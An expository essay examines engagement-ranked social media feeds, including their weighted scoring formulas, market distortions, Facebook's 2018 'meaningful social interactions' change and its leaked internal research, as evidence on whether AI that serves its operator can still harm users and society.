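# Engagement-Optimizing Feeds as a Precedent for AI That Serves Its Operator

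## The argument and how a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that predicts how each user will respond to items such as posts, videos and groups, then uses those predictions to choose and order what the user sees. Such systems produce Facebook's feed, YouTube's homepage and TikTok's For You page. Most social media companies build theirs around engagement, meaning measurable activity such as likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Recommenders are a form of AI that billions of people have used for years, and researchers have studied their effects in some depth.

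Much work on AI alignment is about how to get a system to pursue the goals of its operator, the organization that deploys the system and sets its objective. Some AI researchers argue that engagement-optimizing feeds did this successfully and still left people worse off, because the platform companies wanted engagement and the software delivered it.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can match its operator's intentions perfectly and still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. Their first example is engagement-maximizing feeds, which they say keep people on the platform by trapping them in compulsive scrolling, increasing political polarization and worsening mental health. They then imagine trading bots that obey the letter of financial rules while violating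 their spirit, and AI-run corporations that pursue only shareholder profit. In each case, they write, the system is "locally aligned with the operator's intention" but works against the wider society.

Edelman and colleagues explain this as a chain of translations. A user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommender tracks only engagement metrics, managers look at daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Someone who opens the app to hear from an old friend and someone who opens it out of boredom may leave much the same record, a session and a few likes, and nobody can recover the difference from the resulting revenue figure. Edelman and colleagues concede that real institutions are not layered this neatly. They attribute part of the problem to treating choices as preferences. A record of what people chose mixes their considered values with impulse,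 social pressure and addiction, and doesn't show which is which.

*Full-Stack Alignment* is mostly a proposal for better ways of representing human values, and it discusses the feed in only a few sentences. It cites other work for the harms and does not test them, so the example is only as well supported as that work.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit drew an earlier version of the distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They define direct alignment as agreement between an AI system and its operator, and social alignment as agreement between the system and everyone it affects. The two would coincide if operators were perfectly altruistic. Otherwise they can differ wherever the system affects people who never agreed to it and aren't compensated.

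### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that many commercial systems share. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially billions, to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A more careful model scores each candidate for the user, and the highest-scoring ones go to the top of the feed. Many systems make one more pass so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

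The scoring step matters most here. For each candidate the model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each thing the user might do: like the post, reply to it, share it, linger on it. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

score(post) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(post)

Here pₐ(post) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this post, wₐ is the weight on that action, and the sum runs over all the actions. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by Meta engineers, gives the same expression for Instagram and calls it the value model. The version in use also multiplies some groups of terms together, and some terms are predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), by LinkedIn engineers, describes a version that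 includes the probability that a member spends more than some threshold of time on a post and the probability that the member likes, comments on or shares it.

Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to publish its formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses three of Twitter's published weights in its own copy of the ranker: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the model predicts that a user will like a friend's holiday photo with probability 10%, retweet it with probability 1% and reply with probability 0.2%. On those three terms, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027, or about 0.09. A provocative question about politics, with a 2% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 2% of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.29. The question therefore ranks far above the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

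In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the model in effect estimates the probabilities in that sum from data on how similar users treated similar posts. It is not especially good at predicting what any one person will do, though it does well in the aggregate. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

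Someone at the company chooses the weights, since no fact about users makes one reply worth 27 likes. Companies often revise these choices, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. Twitter's file of weights changed once shortly after its release. In some systems employees set the weights by hand, as Facebook's did for its 2018 ranking change. At Instagram an automated procedure tunes the weights against a few headline metrics by testing settings on live traffic, so people choose the metrics instead of the weights.

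Chen and colleagues report that the main test for most new terms in the formula is sessions, the number of separate visits to the app. Sessions are their best stand-in for daily users. They are also the hardest metric to inflate by reordering posts, because each session is a separate decision to come back. For example, when the company ran the feed with and without its terms for sharing posts outside Instagram, the terms raised such sharing by about 59% but sessions by less than 0.1%. The company also added a term that predicts whether a viewer will ask for more posts like a recommended one. It shipped this term because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

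"The feed maximizes engagement" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four levels of objective. The highest level is company goals, such as daily users and revenue. The second is team goals, which a company measures over six to twelve months against a group of users who do not get the new features. The third is the results of the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a change launches, and the fourth is the weights in the ranking formula. A company can therefore use a ranking formula that maximizes engagement while its company-level goal is something else.

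### Why a profitable choice can hurt people

If a company could profit only by making people better off, a system that served the company well would be harmless. Economists have studied the conditions that let companies profit without making people better off, here called market distortions, and four of them matter for feeds.

An externality is a harm that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an app whose driving directions send traffic through a quiet neighborhood, where residents who never installed the app put up with the congestion. With a feed, people who never read a false news story may have to live with the result of an election it swayed. Those who did read the story may have enjoyed it, in which case their behavior gives the company no sign that anything is wrong.

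An internality is a cost that people impose on their later selves. The standard example is a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette, and the equivalent for feeds is a person still scrolling at one in the morning. Recommenders are prone to causing internalities because they learn from behavior that takes almost no deliberation, such as watching a video. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who said in 2016 that they trained their model on watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because watches were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Some economists and computer scientists now model users who want one thing and click another.

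Advertising is probably the most popular explanation of what went wrong with feeds, but it is incomplete. The customers of free commercial television are advertisers, who buy viewers' attention, so a program that people half-regret watching can sell as many advertisements as one they treasure. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published the same analysis of feeds, arguing that companies tune them for session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers represent the attention they can sell. But *Beyond Engagement*, the Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, points out that engagement dominates recommendations under every business model, including at the BBC, which does not depend on advertisers at home. However a system is funded, people have to engage with it to use it.

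Network effects arise when a service is worth more to each person the more others use it. A parent who dislikes a messaging app keeps it because the school class arranges everything there, and being the only one to leave would mean missing the birthday parties. People can therefore stay on a service that leaves them worse off overall. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students, with real money at stake. The platforms looked beneficial by the standard measure, which is what each person gains from using the service while everyone else goes on using it. Once the economists also counted the harm that other people's use does to those who stay off, the benefit turned negative. Some active users would prefer that the platform did not exist. Heavy use in such a market is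 poor evidence that people are glad of the product.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

For feeds to serve as a precedent, four claims have to hold. They are logically separate, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Company papers, published code and leaked documents bear most directly on whether the feed did what its operator chose, because they record what managers asked for and how they reacted to the results. The Instagram paper settles a fair part of the question for one feed, at least at the level of weights. The richest material on managers' intentions is the collection that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. However, Narayanan found few documents in it from after the first half of 2020, and an internal memo may show what one team believed without showing what the company decided.

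*That choice departed from the interests of users or the public.* An audit can help test this claim by recording what a feed shows and comparing it with some standard, such as users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see rather than what they click on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that its algorithm picked for them. An audit establishes what was on the screen, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that changed anyone.

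*Optimizing for that choice made harm worse than a realistic alternative would have.* Randomized experiments are the obvious way to test this: assign some users to the usual ranking and others to a different feed, then compare. The alternative is often a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ordinary feed in these experiments ranks posts by many terms besides engagement, including ones that push down low-quality posts, and the "chronological" feed usually keeps some content filters. The experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking. There is also a dispute over whether a chronological feed is a realistic alternative. Instagram reported that before it introduced ranking in 2016, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, and Narayanan concludes from such figures that a large platform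 under competitive pressure can no longer offer only a chronological feed.

Experiments on individuals are more deeply limited in measuring harms to society as a whole, because they assume that what happens to one participant does not affect the others. If a feed damages trust in elections, it does so for people in both arms and for people who have never opened the app, so the two arms may look identical. Narayanan thinks such experiments cannot detect these harms even in theory. He is right that a null result cannot rule them out. But the same limit leaves people who allege these harms without the best kind of evidence, and a null result does not support their claim.

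The argument assumes that the same conditions hold for other AI. Studies of feeds can't establish this, because it depends on how the other product makes money, who bears its costs, and what signals its developers train it on. A trading bot, for example, has no users to hook, and a company that relies on subscriptions loses revenue when customers regret paying. The examples Edelman and colleagues add beyond feeds are reasonable forecasts, but a reader could accept everything they say about feeds and still reject the extension to other AI.

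### A faithful servant or a bad target

The same history also supports a rival reading, that the feed never served its operator especially well. The company wanted users who would stay for years and keep bringing in revenue, but it could not tell which posts would achieve that. Engineers could measure engagement with every post within seconds, so they used it as a proxy, and the software maximized the proxy. On this reading, the feed is an example of a badly specified objective, which alignment researchers already worry about, and we can learn little from it about what happens when an AI system does exactly what a company wants.

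Clickbait fits the rival reading best. Early recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, so publishers learned to write headlines that drew clicks to worthless articles. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops measuring what it used to. The platforms had not wanted clickbait and began suppressing it.

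Cunningham and colleagues collected several longer tests with a similar pattern, in which the short-run and long-run results pointed in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely for clicks and began to count watch time as well; clicks fell at first and retention later rose. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. A company that ran only short tests would have chosen the feed that did worse on its own measures in the long run.

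These are good reasons to doubt that early engagement ranking served the companies faithfully, but they don't refute the argument, because of how the companies later changed their formulas. They moved from clicks toward watch time and then toward return visits, and each change brought the formula closer to what the company wanted. The changes brought it closer to what users would want on reflection only where that happened to agree with the company's goals. Return visits don't necessarily show that users would want the feed on reflection, since people also come back out of habit or because their friends are there. By 2026 Instagram was judging most new ranking terms on sessions and accepting small losses of viewing time for other goals, so it fits the argument's well-served operator better than YouTube did in 2011.

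A company's response to learning that a change would reduce both harm and visits shows which of the two readings fits. If its only problem was measurement, it adopts the change. If its interests diverge from those of its users, it weakens or drops the change, and the feed keeps ranking posts as the company instructs.

Earlier writers on aligning recommender systems mostly leaned toward optimism. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon complained that the big platforms optimized metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about." They estimated that people spend about 100 million person-years a year on the major services, and that improving that time by 1% through better recommendations would equal a gain of a million years of healthy life annually, though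 Vendrov added that he had very low confidence in the numbers. They blamed the problem on technical difficulty and on the lack of any single firm that would capture the benefits of solving it. They expected companies to invest heavily once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative."

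Vendrov and Nixon then joined Jonathan Stray and two others on the 2021 paper, which named the "recommender alignment problem": fitting recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society together. Stray and colleagues found that companies handle it in three steps. Staff notice and name a bad outcome, such as clickbait, train a classifier on labeled examples to detect it, and adjust the ranking to show less of it. This process handles one problem at a time, usually after the problem has spread, and a fix can cause the next one. A company that optimizes for time in the app instead of clicks, for example, gets less clickbait but perhaps more addiction. Later work has tried to put values into the ranking formula directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues had a language model label the human values that each post expresses,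 then ranked posts by a weighted combination of those labels. The arithmetic barely changes, but users can set the weights themselves. Vendrov also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which shifts the emphasis from the recommender to the institution that runs it.

All of this assumes that one can check whether a feed is "aligned with users." An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender read Vendrov and Nixon's essay and replied on the Forum, professing not to know what the phrase meant: "How does one go about measuring how much a recommender is aligned"? The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in that sense the recommender is already aligned. Users say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix followed what people said and more of them cancelled, the engineer asked, which preference was the true one?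 On this view, because Netflix earns its money from subscriptions and not from hours watched, it would be misaligned with its customers only if their spending did not reflect what they wanted.

Other readers offered partial answers. One, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, suggested as a minimal standard that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. Researchers can at least ask people about that in an experiment, and Bursztyn and colleagues asked their students a similar question. The other common approach is to ask users about individual posts, which five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop were already doing. The answers are sparse, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2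 with people's actual answers. The engineer's question was fair, and anyone who says that a feed served its company at its users' expense needs some answer to it, because without a measure of the users' interests nobody can say how far the feed departed from them.

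## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In early 2018, Facebook adopted a practical answer to the Netflix engineer's question of how anyone would measure whether a recommender serves its users. The company decided which interactions between people counted as valuable, gave each kind a number of points, and began ordering its News Feed by the points it expected each post to earn. It called the measure "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would be good for people's well-being. By the end of the year, some of Facebook's researchers were warning that the change rewarded outrage.

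Outsiders know this because Frances Haugen took her collection of internal documents to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. The Wall Street Journal first reported on the collection in a 2021 series called the Facebook Files. Seventeen news organizations then obtained the redacted copies, which journalists call the Facebook Papers. The collection contains more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues of the ones Gizmodo has published. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz, gives the most detailed account of the 2018 change and is also in the congressional record.

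### Why Facebook changed the formula

Throughout 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less and less. They had also been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. One data scientist said in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined." Their best guess was that video and other professional material was part of the cause.

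In public, Zuckerberg gave a different reason. He said research had shown that passively watching things on Facebook was worse for people than interacting with each other, so the feed would favor friends and family over publishers. He presented this as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook, but added that doing the right thing would help the business in the long run. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had been giving slightly too much weight to time spent and too little to contact between people.

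The documents don't show that well-being was a cover story for a commercial motive. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The planners seem to have thought that, over a few years, what was good for users was also good for Facebook. This makes the launch an awkward example of an operator's choice departing from users' interests. If it did, the cause was how Facebook turned "meaningful" into numbers, or what it did once the complaints arrived.

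### The points

Facebook put together the first version of its new ranking in just over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by Rachel Metz of CNN, describes the process, drawing on an internal note from December 2017. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. They also used earlier experiments, in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than they otherwise would have, to predict how many extra posts each kind of feedback would prompt people to write. The points for a comment therefore reflect both how much people said they valued comments and how effectively comments got them to post again, which was the behavior Facebook wanted to restore.

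For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction ("love," "haha," "wow," "sad" or "angry") or a reshare with no added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, using 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

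Hagey and Horwitz give the same numbers as Metz for likes, reactions, plain reshares and significant comments, and mention the multipliers without their values. For events, Metz gives an RSVP 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. The reporters may have read different versions, since Facebook revised the metric several times. The discrepancy hardly matters here because anger rarely prompts an RSVP.

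The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* left many readers believing that Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* correctly objected that all five emoji were worth the same 5 points, so "love" counted for as much as "angry." That weight dates from 2017, before MSI, and Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. But the equal weight itself worried one employee, who had asked whether it would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content," as Nieman Lab (2021) reported.

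This example uses invented posts and probabilities with Facebook's actual points to show how the points change a feed. Post A is a friend's photo of a repainted kitchen. Post B is a complaint calling the new bike lane on Main Street a disgrace.

| Action | Points | Post A: probability | Post A: score | Post B: probability | Post B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
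| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.21 | | 0.83 |

On likes alone, the kitchen post ranks first because the user is more than three times as likely to like it. Under MSI, the bike lane complaint scores about four times as high as the kitchen post, and most of its score comes from a 2% chance of a comment. Even if the kitchen post comes from a close friend, at full weight, and the complaint comes from a stranger, at 0.3, the complaint still ranks higher, with a score of 0.25. Facebook's real ranking had many more terms, so no actual feed worked exactly this way, but a factor of 30 is hard to offset.

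The points don't depend on the meaning of what people wrote. "You are an idiot, Dave" has five different words, so it counts as a significant comment, while "Congratulations!" does not. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document mentioned no survey questions about the content of posts or comments.

### What staff, publishers and parties reported

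The change worked for the company for about a year. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, MSI had increased daily users, revenue and even time spent looking at the feed. The accounts conflict on time, perhaps because one covers the whole platform and the other only the News Feed. Both show gains in daily users, a measure closer to Facebook's goal. But in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by that September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions.

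Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had got worse. Users did find posts from people close to them more meaningful, as the planners had hoped, but the points given for comments and reshares caused problems.

That fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was what spread. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories struggled to reach readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on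 viral posts and its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

In a November 2018 memo, a Facebook researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, since a story about a hot topic might attract both clicks and angry comments. The researcher still concluded that the incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission," and compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until people notice what it does to them. Other data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favored.

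Political parties complained too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on a trip to Europe where they had asked parties about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." Several parties said engagement with positive and policy posts had collapsed. Facebook researchers heard similar things from Taiwan and India.

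Leaked memos like these are hard to weigh as evidence. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, told Platformer for *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that most of the leaked "documents" are posts and comment threads on the company's internal network, where anyone could write about anything. On this account, some of the "internal debate" in the press was "posters posting because they are procrastinating from doing their real job." Because the copies leave out names and job titles, readers often can't tell whether a writer had any say in decisions. For example, a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" answered "Probably," then argued that ranked feeds had devalued friendship by making it effortless to add people one barely cares about. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's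 What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The presentation is one employee's essay and isn't evidence of what the company believed.

Facebook's internal memos from 2018 and 2019 are good evidence of what the company knew and why it changed the ranking. Researchers wrote them about their own work, and they show that staff had raised concerns about the change by the end of 2018. They also record the engagement figures that staff were trying to improve. They are poor evidence of how much angrier Facebook became. The Polish figure of 80% negative posts is one team's estimate of its own output, given to visitors from the company it was blaming. The memos also don't show what the parties would have posted under the old formula. In Spain, the digital security firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on public pages about politics and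 social issues in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism. The News Feed changed partway through those months, so the figure can't separate the effect of the ranking change from that of the clashes.

Facebook's usual tests could not have separated them either. Those tests keep some users on an old formula and compare them with everyone else. But a party writes each post for all of its followers, so no group of parties remained under the old ranking for comparison.

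### The supply effect

Ranking affects which posts people write, as well as which existing posts they see. For example, a local paper might post "Council approves school budget" on Monday and "Council guts school music program" on Thursday. If the second got ten times the comments and reached many more people, the editor would see that in the numbers without knowing the ranking formula, and after a few months most of the paper's headlines would resemble Thursday's. This supply effect reaches even readers who switch to a chronological feed, because they find the same headlines there.

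David Clementson, a communication scholar, calls ranking a "selection environment" in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation. Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everybody gradually changes. Clementson thinks this explains how experiments on ranked feeds can find little short-term persuasion while the risk to the whole system remains serious. The logic is sound, since both groups in an experiment like Meta's during the 2020 election draw on the same stock of posts, but the supply effect still needs evidence of its own.

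Researchers have measured how feed ranking affects what publishers post by comparing those posts with the same publishers' work outside the feed. Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to show more quality news, and Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared what German newspapers posted there with what they printed. Posts about substantive political issues rose by about 30% relative to the print editions. The increase was politically balanced, apart from extra coverage for the Left Party, which the papers had previously neglected. The effect did some good in this case, and it came from a ranking change meant to promote quality. How publishers respond to a ranking change depends on what the platform chooses to reward.

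In *Platforms as Editors* (2025), Yikang Shen, a doctoral candidate at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same comparison for American papers. Shen matched online and print headlines for the same articles in eleven major newspapers between 2017 and 2024, and scored each headline for emotional tone and, using phrases from the Congressional Record, for political slant. Online headlines were more negative than the print ones. They also leaned further left, except at The Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further right. In July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content, in part by giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts. This partly undid MSI for politics. Online headlines promptly moved toward the print versions in slant, but not in tone.

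This is the best evidence that the supply effect exists for Facebook and news, but it only half supports the story from 2018. BuzzFeed and the European parties complained about negativity, which did not change. Slant did change, and that matters in its own right. The result is also hard to interpret because Facebook was pulling back from news altogether in those years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news organizations' posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. Editors may have stopped writing for Facebook because it mattered less to them. That would still be a response to ranking, but a different one from supplying slant because the formula favored it. In Shen's economic model, the algorithm nearly tripled the reward for slanted headlines beyond what readers' own tastes would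 justify, and removing that boost would eliminate about 90% of the extra slant. Unlike the shift in July 2022, the 90% estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to measure incivility in all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009, and found that it rose 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and members who received that feedback were more likely to be uncivil in their next tweets. The British magazine The Psychologist noted that the same politicians did not become similarly ruder on the floor of the House, so the medium seems to have mattered. But Twitter was still chronological for roughly the first half of that period, and politicians could see their likes and retweets without any ranking algorithm. Ranking by engagement strengthens an incentive that already existed, because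 it shows uncivil tweets to more people.

Likes and retweets are also a misleading guide to what the public wants. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* found that, among 6,135 tweets by U.S. senators, those dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with opponents. But when the researchers showed such tweets to a broader sample of Americans, people if anything preferred the constructive ones. A senator guided by likes and retweets would therefore be moving away from most voters.

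The one independent check for Poland comes from Dominik Batorski, whose analytics firm Sotrender tracks social media. He analyzed the major parties' public posts for a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mixture had done well before. This matches the change in incentives that the parties described, but their behavior fits less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI. Law and Justice, which was in government, became more positive on its main page. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the nastier campaigning happened elsewhere, so the party that reported going to 80% negative could still have been telling the truth.

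Poland's far-right Confederation party did not complain about the change. Its head of social media called the formula a "hate algorithm" and said the party was good with emotional messages. In one week in 2020, the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties were all Confederation's. A feed can change politics this way even if no party changes what it writes, because the ranking gives more room to those who already write what it rewards.

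### Local parties in the United States

The best-known outside study of the 2018 change is *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (2022). Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah collected engagement data for the pages of more than a thousand county-level American parties and used a changepoint model, a statistical method that searches for the date when a series' behavior shifts. Republican and Democratic pages had received about the same engagement for years, but Republican pages pulled ahead near the end of 2018.

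*New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022), an interview with two of the researchers, gives the raw counts. In the first half of 2018, users shared local Democratic posts 222,297 times and Republican posts 150,862 times. In the first half of 2019, the figures were 800,659 and 1,684,586. Republican shares grew about elevenfold and Democratic shares less than fourfold, although the Democrats posted more often.

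Meta called the finding "implausible." Its spokesperson said that MSI had reduced the amount of public content on the platform, including posts from parties, and that a divisive election cycle was a better explanation. But the jump did not appear on Twitter, where the same parties were fighting the same election. The timing is a better objection, because Facebook launched MSI in January and the break came in the fall. Reuning, quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, conceded that without access to the algorithm nobody could say what caused the change, only that it was specific to Facebook and affected a large number of parties. If the ranking was responsible, the abruptness suggests that it was promoting different posts, since hundreds of county committees were unlikely to have all learned to write differently in the same few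 weeks.

National Republicans were making the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative video, and he and party leaders took their complaints to Facebook in June 2018. The law firm Covington (2019) interviewed conservatives for an audit that Facebook commissioned, and several said the change had cut the reach of conservative news more than liberal news. Some of them had grounds for saying so. Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while ABC News lost 12%. The same formula can affect county parties and national websites differently. But politicians, both European and American, are unreliable witnesses to how an algorithm has affected them.

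### Facebook's reply

Facebook publicly responded in 2021 that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions. A spokesman said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, and it wasn't. These are decent arguments that Facebook isn't the chief cause of polarization, but Facebook's researchers hadn't claimed in the memos that it was. They had written that the new ranking pushed publishers and parties toward negativity, which could be true even if a country's divisions were old or were shrinking for other reasons.

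The company also disputed what its engagement figures meant. A spokesperson told the Post that the posts with the most reactions and comments are not necessarily the ones most people see, and the data on who sees what are not public. This is a fair warning about counts like those for the Confederation and the county parties, but sharing does track viewing to some extent. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, used Meta data to study 130,448 widely shared web addresses and found that sharing reliably predicted views. They also examined how partisanship and source quality altered the relationship.

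Facebook could have promoted anger without anyone intending to. A team under a tight deadline chose weights for comments without asking what was in the comments, and the company's internal note recorded that revenue went up. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that Facebook deliberately pushed anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, gave Hagey and Horwitz an answer closer to the evidence. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find those exploits and limit the damage. On that account, MSI was a bad target that the company would correct as it learned. By April 2019, a Facebook data scientist was already proposing to slow the spread of posts reshared far beyond the original poster's friends.

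## Facebook's tests and rejected fixes

Backstrom's defense implies that Facebook would adopt a fix once its staff found one. They found many between 2016 and 2021, and leaked documents trace several from proposal to decision. Facebook adopted some as proposed, weakened others and rejected a few.

### The 64% figure

In 2016 Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist, studied large political groups in Germany. (A group is a shared page that people join to post to one another.) Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) described her presentation in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Extremist content was thriving in more than a third of the groups. Most of them were private or secret, and a subset of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on them. One line from the presentation became famous: "64% of all extremist group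 joins are due to our recommendation tools." Most of these joins came from two features that suggest groups to users, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover."

The research concerned Germany, despite the word "all." Other employees told the Journal that the problem wasn't unique to Germany, which is plausible, but the article has no figure for any other country. Warner, Hirono and Menendez (2020), three U.S. senators, quoted the 64% in a letter to Facebook without mentioning Germany. A witness before the House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol remembered Germany but changed the finding, saying that about 65% of the people who joined neo-Nazi groups there did so because Facebook had recommended them.

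That "because" is hard to establish. Suppose users joined extremist groups 1,000 times, and 640 of those joins began with a click on a suggestion. Some of the 640 may have happened anyway, through a search or a friend's invitation. If half would have, removing the suggestions would have prevented 320 joins, or 32% of all the joins. Click records don't show how many joins would have happened anyway, but an experiment that hid the suggestions from a random set of users could measure this.

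The 64% figure also needs a comparison. If suggestions also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, then they were just how people found groups, and the software didn't particularly favor extremist ones. But the figure could also be too low. Someone who joined on Facebook's suggestion might have invited three friends, whose joins would count as invitations. Private groups are also harder to find unaided, so fewer of those 640 joins may have happened without the suggestion. The true effect could be higher or lower than 64%, but even half that would have been worth acting on, since Facebook's own software was offering these groups to strangers.

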